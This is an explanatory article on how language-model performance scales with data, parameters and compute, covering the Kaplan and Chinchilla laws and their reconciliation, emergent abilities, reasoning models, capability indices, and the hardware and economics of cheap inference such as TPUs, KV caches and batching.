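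In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error changes with the amount of training data for four kinds of task. They trained models on pieces of each data set, typically starting at around 0.1% of the examples and doubling from there. For each piece they searched for the model size with the lowest error on separate test examples, then fitted a power law to the best results. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

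| Task | Exponent | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising images | 0.309 | 9x |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | 10x |
| Translating | 0.128 | 220x |
| Predicting the next character | 0.0936 | 1,600x |
| Predicting the next word | 0.0656 | 39,000x |

Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, and real models improved much more slowly than that. Better designs didn't change the exponent. Two different networks for predicting words had almost the same exponent, and a better training algorithm lowered the character model's loss by about 5% at every size of data set. If this holds generally, a better method lowers the loss once, by about the same percentage at every size, and any further progress has to come from more data and larger models. But Hestness and colleagues tested only a handful of designs, all from before transformers became common.

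Nobody has a settled explanation for why the curves are power laws, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out. One idea is that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, some needed constantly and most rarely. Larger models would then learn progressively rarer skills, each of which lowers the average loss by less.

### Larger models or more text

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues measured how the performance of transformers changes with scale. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Performance improved as a power law with each of three resources (model size, training data and compute), as long as the other two weren't limiting it.

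| What increases | Exponent | Fall in loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5.1% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6.4% |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3.4% |

The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

A developer with more compute can train a larger model or train on more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of the extra compute for size. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times as large and train on only 1.8 times as many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this seems to contradict the exponents, since the one for data is larger than the one for parameters. The advice came from other curves, which tracked the loss during training. In those, the part of the loss caused by too few training steps shrank with an exponent of 0.76,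 ten times the exponent for parameters, so extra steps soon stopped being worth the compute.

Developers followed the advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. Yet all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded that these models were much too large for their compute. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they chose nine fixed amounts of compute, up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of different sizes with each. Medium-sized models reached the lowest loss, because small ones had too few parameters and large ones used up the compute after too little text. From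 how the best size changed with the compute budget, the team concluded that parameters and tokens should grow equally fast, each by a factor of about 3.2 for every tenfold increase in compute.

The researchers tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with almost 200 times the compute of the largest of those experiments. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters, 70 billion, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts. Training at this scale was too expensive for more than one comparison, so the result confirmed that a smaller model trained on more text does better, but not the exact best balance between the two.

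### Why the two studies disagreed

The dispute was about the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it at 0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues at about 0.5. Hoffmann's team suspected that the difference came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, and Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every model.

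In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the older result as it stood before a correction lowered it to 0.73, then changed the set-up in stages.

| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| As in Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Including the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
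| A shorter warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| A learning rate schedule that matches the length of the run | 0.57 |
| Batch size, learning rate and another setting tuned for each model size | 0.50 |

The learning rate schedule made little difference, and the last set-up reached 0.50 without lowering the learning rate. The warm-up, the opening stretch of training when the learning rate rises from near zero, mattered more. It lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was more than the smallest models needed for their whole training, so it made them seem to need more text than they did.

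*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the gap to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers. These are a negligible share of a large model but can be more than half of a tiny one. When Pearce and Song left the same parameters out of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and looked only at small models, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. Porian and colleagues found that counting explained less than half of their gap, partly because they started from the uncorrected figure. Both papers arrived at an exponent close to 0.5 and traced the error to extrapolating quirks of small models to large ones along a straight line.

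### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the loss L from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text.

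| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Corrected | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) published the corrected values in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Without access to the original data, they reconstructed 240 training runs from a published graph, reading each loss from the colour of a dot. The original formula fitted these runs badly. Its constants also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. Hoffmann and colleagues then found that their fitting software had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped too early. The published paper also rounded β to 0.28, which alone inflates the third term by about 13% for a typical data set. The corrected formula gives roughly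 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' other methods.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) also found that the published parameter counts differ by up to 15% from those given by a standard formula. Refitting with either set of counts still gave about 20 tokens per parameter. However, adding the same number of parameters to every model's count, or subtracting the same number from each, made the best ratio of tokens to parameters change as compute grew. This fits Pearce and Song's account, because leaving out the token tables is roughly that kind of error.

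### A thousand times as much compute

The formula can show what more compute buys. By the 6ND rule, N × D equals C/6, so a larger model has to train on less text. The lowest loss comes when

αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ

At that point, moving a little compute between parameters and tokens no longer helps. For 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly the compute used for Chinchilla, the best choice is 74 billion parameters and 1.36 trillion tokens. The second term of the formula is then 0.080 and the third is 0.076, so the loss is 1.817 + 0.080 + 0.076 = 1.973. The table goes up to slightly more compute than was used for Grok 4.

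| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the floor E | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 74 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.156 | 1.973 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 240 billion | 4.2 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 780 billion | 13 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 trillion | 39 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor, which is the part that compute can remove. The exponent is αβ/(α + β), or 0.178, so each increase multiplies that part by 10^−0.178, or 0.66. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.053, the second by 0.035 and the third by 0.023. A thousand times as much compute therefore lowers the total loss by 5.6% and removes 71% of the loss above the floor.

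The lower rows are long extrapolations, since the largest model behind the fit had 16 billion parameters. The floor is also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03, which is more than the gain from the last tenfold increase in compute. Kaplan and colleagues' power law has no floor, so it predicts a 29% fall in loss for the same thousandfold increase. They did expect the curve to flatten eventually.

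Near the optimum, the exact balance between model size and training text matters little. With the compute in the first row, a model half the optimal size trained on twice as much text has a loss only 0.005 higher, and about 18% more compute would make up for that. Developers can therefore halve the cost of running a model by spending modestly more on training. But a large imbalance wastes a lot of compute. By the corrected formula, a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher with about half of Gopher's compute.

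### From loss to test scores

Gopher and Chinchilla also show how much a small change in loss can matter. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a difference of 1.3%. Yet on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly and Gopher 60.0%. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. The better balance of parameters and text does not account for all of this improvement, because Hoffmann and colleagues also improved the training algorithm and slightly changed the mix of training text.

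Such gains barely show in the average loss because most tokens are easy to predict. Even a small model can complete a common phrase, so larger models improve mainly on the few tokens that depend on knowledge or reasoning, such as many of the answers in an exam. Suppose the whole fall of 0.026 came from one token in a hundred. The loss on those tokens would fall by 2.6, and the probability of the right token would rise 13-fold, for example from 5% to 67%.

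Test scores can't follow a power law all the way, because they have a floor and a ceiling. A model that knows nothing gets 25% on a test with four choices per question, and no model can get more than 100%. In between, the score rises quickly as the model becomes able to answer the many questions of medium difficulty. The result is an S-shaped curve. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, fitted one to MMLU scores:

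score = b + M / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score of a very weak model, M is the difference between b and the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets how steep the curve is. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Gundlach and colleagues calculated each model's loss from the Chinchilla formula instead of measuring it. Their 80% ceiling also reflects the models they had, none of which scored higher.

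The same tenfold increase in compute may raise a model's test score by 30 points if the score starts in the middle of the range, but do nothing if it starts near the bottom or the top. When a score levels off near the top, it is often only because the test has become too easy.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these emergent abilities and argued that nobody could have predicted them from the results of smaller models. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that most of the jumps came from how the tasks were scored. Many tasks gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. When the scoring gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly with size.

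Tasks with several steps show how this can happen. If a model has to get every step right and the steps are independent, its chance of success is its accuracy on one step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Accuracy on one step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 80% | 11% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

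Accuracy on a single step may rise steadily across this whole range, while success on a 50-step task stays close to zero until the very end and then rises sharply. To someone who tests only the whole task, the ability will seem to appear suddenly.

Scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump in ability. When Hestness and colleagues trained image recognisers on fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the models did no better than guessing, measured by either loss or the percentage of correct answers. Because loss reflects partial progress, this means the models had learned almost nothing. Gundlach and colleagues likewise think smooth curves describe some abilities well and sudden jumps describe others better.

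Whether the jump comes from the scoring makes little difference to people who use AI. A program that completes 8% of 50-step jobs is useless for most purposes, while one that completes 61% may be worth paying for. The dispute matters more for forecasting, because if the underlying progress is smooth, developers can predict a jump by measuring accuracy on single steps, provided they know in advance which steps the task needs.

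### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that the scaling laws should impress people less than they do. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050, compute must grow with the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling the accuracy takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Computer scientists would normally consider a problem intractable if the compute it needed grew this fast. He adds that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each clearly better than the model before, but each took about 70 times as much compute, which people in most fields would call a failure to scale.

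His main point holds, because each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute again. But the 20th power depends on how he measures accuracy. The corrected Chinchilla formula has a floor of 1.82, so no amount of compute could halve a loss of 1.97. If accuracy means getting closer to that floor, gains require much less compute. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 49 times as much compute, and for well-balanced models a 70-fold increase cuts it by slightly more than half. That is still a large increase, but it fits better with the obvious improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

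Falling compute prices only partly answer Ord. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grows 49% a year, and at that rate it takes almost six years for the same money to buy ten times as much compute. Better methods, which cut the compute needed by perhaps a factor of three each year, would together with falling prices reduce the wait to about a year and a half. Developers moved faster than that only because they also spent much more.

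The other reply, which Ord makes himself, is that small gains in accuracy can be very valuable, as they are in the 50-step task. Revenue may grow much faster than any technical measure of quality, and a system that could do half of all human work would justify almost any training cost. In 2020, the largest training runs were still cheap enough that a big company could afford runs thousands of times larger. Ord concludes that AI has progressed impressively each year but poorly relative to the money spent.

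Gundlach and colleagues use the same diminishing returns to compare a developer that increases its spending 3.6-fold every year with one that spends a constant amount, when both benefit from better chips and methods. They conclude that the gap in loss between the two developers' models grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, because both models approach the same minimum loss. The data they collected on real models are inconclusive, and they say the argument may fail for models that do more than imitate human text.

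### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since 2024, developers have put growing amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts as well as by imitation. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks the answers, for example by running the code the model wrote. Training then adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This method works best for mathematics and programming because a program can easily check the answers.

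Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. At inference, a model does a fixed amount of calculation per token, so its main way to use more compute on a hard problem is to write more tokens. It can split the problem into steps, check its results and start again if they look wrong. Writing 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 200 times as much compute as a direct answer of 100 tokens.

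OpenAI released its first models of this kind, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. It published a chart of o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high school students. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, whether the compute was used for reinforcement learning or for reasoning. Ord counts the chart as evidence for his paradox because each equal gain in accuracy again required multiplying the compute.

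Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* roughly estimates that ten times as much effective compute improves a model by about one standard deviation among people in a profession, the distance from the middle of the field to the top 16%. In programming and mathematics contests, o1 was about one standard deviation better than o1-preview, and o3, from 2025, was about one better than o1. According to OpenAI, o3 used ten times the compute of o1. The tenfold difference in compute between o1-preview and o1 is only a guess, and three models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule.

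Compute for reasoning can partly replace compute for training. Gundlach and colleagues use a model in which a developer can halve one and double the other without changing the result. If that is right, longer reasoning has the same diminishing returns as larger training runs. A developer pays for training once but pays for reasoning with every answer.

### Epoch AI's capability index

No single test covers the whole period, because old tests become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. Epoch AI therefore combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

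For a similar index of mathematics tests, Epoch AI gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a says how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This is the S-shaped curve again, for a single question. As long as some models have taken both an old test and a new one, the method can put all of them on one scale. But the size of a point depends on the statistical model, so a gain of 14 points isn't a fixed amount of usefulness.

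Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that progress sped up on three of four measures, and that separate trend lines for the two kinds of model predicted later results best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump as well as progress two to three times as fast. The three measures where progress sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth, which gives models five attempts to write working code without tools, but that measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

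The timing of the change is less certain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. It also warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

The index measures progress over time, not per unit of compute. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute at inference all arrived within a few months, and companies rarely publish how much compute they used for each. We therefore can't tell from the 14 points whether developers got more out of each FLOP or used more FLOPs in new places.

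The effect of compute is easier to see when comparing closely related models. Meta trained all its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens, so the one with 70 billion parameters took ten times as much compute as the one with 7 billion. The larger model scored 113.6 points and the smaller one 98.4. The scores are noisy, however, since the model with 13 billion parameters scored a point higher than the one with 34 billion.

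Other pairs of models show what the newer methods add. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model further to make the reasoning model R1, and the score rose from 133.1 to 139.7 within a month, about as much as models without reasoning gained in a year. Between o3 in 2025 and GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more compute on each answer, scored 0.3 to 3 points higher than the standard versions, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run probably took less compute. The size of the final training run is therefore now a poor guide to how good a model is.

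Reinforcement learning started with small compute budgets, so the first tenfold increases were cheap. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that progress in reasoning models would slow significantly. The index showed no slowdown by June 2026. The best score rose about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and at the same pace from then to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

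## How running a model became cheap enough for everyday use

A model that works well in the laboratory can still cost too much to offer to the public, because every use takes compute. Google faced this problem with speech recognition in 2013.

### Google's first TPU

Deep neural networks had cut the word error rate in speech recognition by 30%, the biggest gain in 20 years. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), Google's planners then projected that the company would have to double its data centres if people used the new method for three minutes of voice search a day. Doing so with ordinary CPUs would have been very expensive. Google's engineers had discussed special chips since 2006, but before this projection the few programs that could use them ran almost for free on the company's spare capacity.

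Google started an urgent project to build a chip for inference only, aiming for ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU. It bought ordinary GPUs for training. The team designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months.

The first TPU has a grid of 256 by 256 units (65,536 in total), and each can multiply two 8-bit integers and add the product to a running total every clock cycle. At 700 million cycles per second, the chip can perform 92 trillion operations per second, counting multiplications and additions separately. Multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers.

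Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU that Google was using in 2015. They ran six networks that represented 95% of Google's neural network inference. On average, weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. Its speedup over the CPU ranged from 1.2 times to 71 times across the six networks. Google had switched off a mode that can raise the K80's clock speed by up to 56%, which is far too little to explain a 15-fold gap.

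Much of the advantage came from response time. Chips work most efficiently on large batches of requests, but larger batches take longer, and users dislike waiting. For one of the networks, the application's developers required 99% of answers to arrive within 7 milliseconds.

| Chip | Batch size at about 7 ms | Answers per second | Share of the chip's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 16 | 5,482 | 42% |
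| GPU | 16 | 13,461 | 37% |
| TPU | 200 | 225,000 | 80% |

The TPU still spent much of its time waiting for memory. It could read only 34 billion bytes per second, about a fifth as much as the GPU, and on average it reached 23% of its peak speed. The team calculated that using the GPU's type of memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed. The largest of the six networks had only 100 million weights. Large language models have hundreds or thousands of times as many, so memory matters even more for them.

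### How a language model writes an answer

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt in parallel, since all its tokens are already there. Then it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored as one byte, runs on a single H100. Processing a 1,000-token prompt takes 140 trillion FLOP, or about 71 milliseconds at the chip's peak 8-bit speed. The chip needs to read the weights only once for all 1,000 tokens.

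The chip has to read all 70 billion bytes of the model's weights again for each token of the answer. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, each read takes 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only 0.07 milliseconds. The model can therefore write at most about 48 tokens per second. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 21 seconds, almost 300 times as long as processing a prompt of the same length. If the chip costs $2 an hour to rent, a million tokens cost about $11.60.

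Batching makes running a model much cheaper because the chip reads the weights once and uses them to write the next token for many users. Modern serving software adds a new request as soon as there is room, instead of waiting for the whole batch to finish. If the weights were the only data to read, about 295 users could share each reading before the arithmetic took as long as the reading itself. A million tokens would then cost about four cents. In practice, memory runs out long before the batch reaches 295 users, because each user also needs some of it.

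### The KV cache

The model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer so that it does not have to repeat most of the attention calculation for each new token. The key helps determine how relevant the earlier token is to the new one, and the value holds the information to pass on. These stored lists are called the KV cache.

If the model has 80 layers, and each key and each value contains 1,024 one-byte numbers, the cache takes up

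2 × 80 × 1,024 ≈ 164,000 bytes per token

A conversation of 8,000 tokens then needs 1.3 GB of memory. An H100 has 80 GB and the model's weights take up 70 GB, so the remaining 10 GB has room for only seven such conversations.

The cache also takes time to read. If W is the size of the weights, B the number of users in the batch, K the size of each user's cache and M the memory bandwidth, the chip time needed per token is

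(W/B + K) / M

A larger batch reduces the first term but not the second, because each user's cache is used only for that user's answers. With 8,000 tokens per user, the two terms are equal at 53 users. With more users than that, reading caches takes most of the time.

Measurements support this breakdown. *SnowballCost* (2026) tests two common serving programs. With short answers, total speed grew almost in proportion to the number of requests running at once. With answers of 32,000 tokens, batching raised total speed only 22.5-fold in one program and 18.8-fold in the other. In another test, four requests with 65,000 tokens shared a chip with twelve that had 2,000. A formula that counted cache time separately for each request predicted that the job would take 459 seconds, and it took 473.

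Linking chips helps with both terms. Eight H100s in a server can split one copy of the weights, which leaves 570 GB for caches instead of the 10 GB left on a single chip. The table shows the effect, again at $2 per chip-hour.

| Set-up | Users | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip, one user, short text | 1 | 48 | 48 | $11.60 |
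| One chip, 8,000 tokens per user | 7 | 42 | 300 | $1.90 |
| Eight chips, 8,000 tokens per user | 434 | 42 | 2,300 | $0.24 |
| Eight chips, 100,000 tokens per user | 34 | 43 | 180 | $3.10 |

The third set-up costs about a fiftieth as much per token as the first, using the same chips and model, and users barely notice the difference in speed. But the provider needs hundreds of simultaneous users to fill the server, which favours large providers over anyone who runs a model alone. Long texts are expensive, as the last row shows, because each takes up 16 GB of memory.

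Real costs are higher than these because the calculation leaves out communication between chips, periods of low demand and memory used for other purposes. *SnowballCost* finds a fixed overhead of about 3.9 milliseconds per step that adding chips doesn't reduce. With that overhead, moving our 70-billion-parameter model from one chip to eight would make it only about four times as fast for a single user.

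Providers have to choose between speed and cost, because smaller batches and more chips per copy of a model give faster answers but make each token cost more. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) analyzes this tradeoff for popular language models by finding the batch sizes and ways of splitting the work that give the highest speed at each cost per token.

### Smaller weights and smaller models

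Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the time needed to read the weights, so a single user of our model could get 96 tokens per second. The gain is larger with many users, because the weights now take up only 35 GB of the H100's memory. That leaves 45 GB for caches, enough for 34 users with 8,000 tokens each, up from seven users. Total speed rises almost fivefold, and the cost per million tokens falls from $1.90 to about 40 cents. The provider has to check that the extra rounding doesn't make the answers noticeably worse.

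Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic instead. A model that has 700 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token needs 80 billion FLOP per token, compared with 140 billion for our model with 70 billion parameters. But the chips still have to hold all 700 billion parameters, which at one byte each is more than eight H100s can store. In a large batch, different tokens use different experts, so the chips also read most of the weights at every step. These models work best when a provider spreads the experts over many chips and has enough users to keep every expert in use.

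*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds this pattern among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It compares models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, with the cost of running the exam. Mixture-of-experts models were often the cheapest way to get a high score, while ordinary models were cheapest for low scores and levelled off at around 60% correct. But the mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so other improvements may explain part of their lead.

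Developers can also cut costs by using a smaller model. They can improve it by training it on extra text or through distillation, in which it learns from a large model. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, whereas the large model can supply a probability for every possible token, so the small model learns which alternatives were nearly as good. The large model can also write worked solutions for the small one to imitate. An expensive training run can therefore make everyday use cheaper, even if few people use the large model directly.

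### A chip for serving reasoning models

Google's TPU 8i, announced in April 2026, shows how the need for larger and faster memory now shapes hardware. The chip has 288 GB of memory, compared with 216 GB for the TPU 8t, and can read 8.6 trillion bytes per second. That bandwidth is about 250 times the first TPU's, while its peak computing speed is only 110 times as high, even though it uses 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones.

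The TPU 8i also has 384 MB of fast memory on the chip, three times as much as the previous generation. Gupta and Mugazambi explain that this lets the chip keep a larger KV cache next to its arithmetic units, so the units are idle less during long answers. At the 164,000 bytes per token in our example, 384 MB would hold only about 2,300 tokens. To keep the cache for a long text entirely in this memory, a provider must either use a model with a more compact cache or divide the cache among many chips.

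Google also changed how the chips connect. The TPU 8i has more direct links between distant chips than a torus network has, so a message can cross a group of 1,024 chips in at most seven steps instead of 16. This especially helps mixture-of-experts models. With a separate unit on each chip, the processor cores combine their partial results in a fifth of the time.

Google says the TPU 8i delivers up to 80% more performance per dollar than the previous generation, particularly for large mixture-of-experts models that must respond quickly. This figure is the manufacturer's best case, so the average gain is probably smaller. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* also lists a planned TPU 8i Max with twice the arithmetic speed, on-chip memory and bandwidth.

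FLOP/s alone is a poor guide to how well a chip serves models. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) therefore also accounts for memory and the links between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined this measure with chip sales data to estimate how much work for AI agents the world's chips could handle. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit computing speed grew only 2.6-fold.

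### How fast the cost has fallen

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. By their comparison, it fell four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the cost of lithium batteries. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the trend from 2023, and coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available.

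An OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. The cost fell more than 700-fold, or about 80-fold a year, much faster than the average. The cost of reaching a given score tends to fall fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 66% a quarter. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, which is still almost fivefold a year.

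Other methods give slower declines.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost of reaching a given score | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark, for models that offered a new best price or score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu, adjusted for ability | Typical list price per token for a given level of ability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (40%) |
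| Zhu, same models | List price per token of models already on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold (7%) |

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token at the time. The token count matters because a reasoning model may have a lower price per token but use many more tokens. For software engineering, they had only 13 suitable observations, and the uncertainty range includes the possibility that costs did not fall.

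In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index for AI models like those that statistical agencies use for computers. It combines 21,024 list prices with an ability score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks. The index fell 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%, though the estimate depends heavily on how the index treats errors in the ability scores. Almost all of the decline came in steps when new models appeared, such as GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in September 2025. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

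The estimates differ partly because they describe different customers. Customers who always switch to the cheapest model that can do a task get savings closer to Roodman and Bye's estimate, while those who stay with the same model save almost nothing. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, because even the lowest price in Zhu's data for models of above-average ability fell by only 37% a year. That figure is based on the price per token, so it misses savings from models that need fewer tokens for the same answer. Zhu also found no clear decline in the price per completed task, but had token counts for too few of the cheapest models to test Roodman and Bye's result.

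Benchmarks may also exaggerate the decline in price. If a small model's training data included the benchmark questions, it can score highly at low cost without being equally good at real work. Six of the nine older benchmarks that Zhu could check showed signs consistent with this. Removing those six reduced the estimated annual fall to between 29% and 32%, depending on the method. The 13-fold figure is therefore best read as the rate for tasks that resemble these benchmarks. For AI services in general, the price of a given level of ability has clearly fallen, but nobody has established how fast.

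### What made it cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate the causes of falling prices. Any company can offer such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They assumed that a fall in the price of open-weight models reflects better hardware and methods, and that any faster fall across all models reflects shrinking profit margins. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, using Epoch AI's estimate that the hardware cost of a fixed level of performance falls 30% a year.

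| Source of the annual fall | Science exam (GPQA Diamond) | Mathematics contest (practice AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| Competition | 1.2x | 2.5x |
| All three multiplied | 5.3x | 11.7x |

On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for about 70% of the fall in cost on the science exam and about half on the mathematics contest. Using Epoch AI's newer figure of a 49% annual gain in hardware performance per dollar would hardly change these shares.

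The estimate for methods is less certain than its consistency suggests. The uncertainty range for open-weight models on the science exam is 2.2-fold to 9.6-fold a year, so the factor of 1.2 for competition could easily be chance. Gundlach and colleagues also used only models that offered a new best price or score. Among all open-weight models, the cost of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have achieved. The researchers suggest that developers of the other models had other priorities, such as speed.

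"Better methods" covers almost everything apart from chips and profit margins, including distillation, mixture-of-experts designs, lower precision, better training data and more efficient serving software. The price data can't show how much each contributed. Some of these methods depend on compute themselves. Distillation, for example, needs a large model for a smaller one to learn from.

Prices can also differ from costs. A company may sell below cost to win customers, or charge extra while it has no competitors. Roodman and Bye suggest that charging extra is one reason prices fall fastest just after a model reaches a new level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues see a similar pattern on the science exam, where costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

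### Why total spending keeps rising

Although a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, the best model has become more expensive to use. On the three benchmarks Gundlach and colleagues studied, the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If the price of inference falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best score costs ten times as much as before. In an extreme case from late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI.

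Part of the progress on benchmarks comes from higher spending. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, results on the science exam improved only about half as fast among the models with the best combinations of price and score. The difference was much smaller in mathematics and software engineering, perhaps because reinforcement learning had improved models in those areas without making each answer more expensive.

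Agents use far more tokens than chatbots. Each time an agent reads a file or runs a program, the model's next prompt includes everything so far plus the new result. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final text has 100,000 tokens, but the prompts for all the steps add up to 2.55 million. A provider that keeps the KV cache between steps processes only the 100,000 new tokens and reuses its earlier work for the other 96%.

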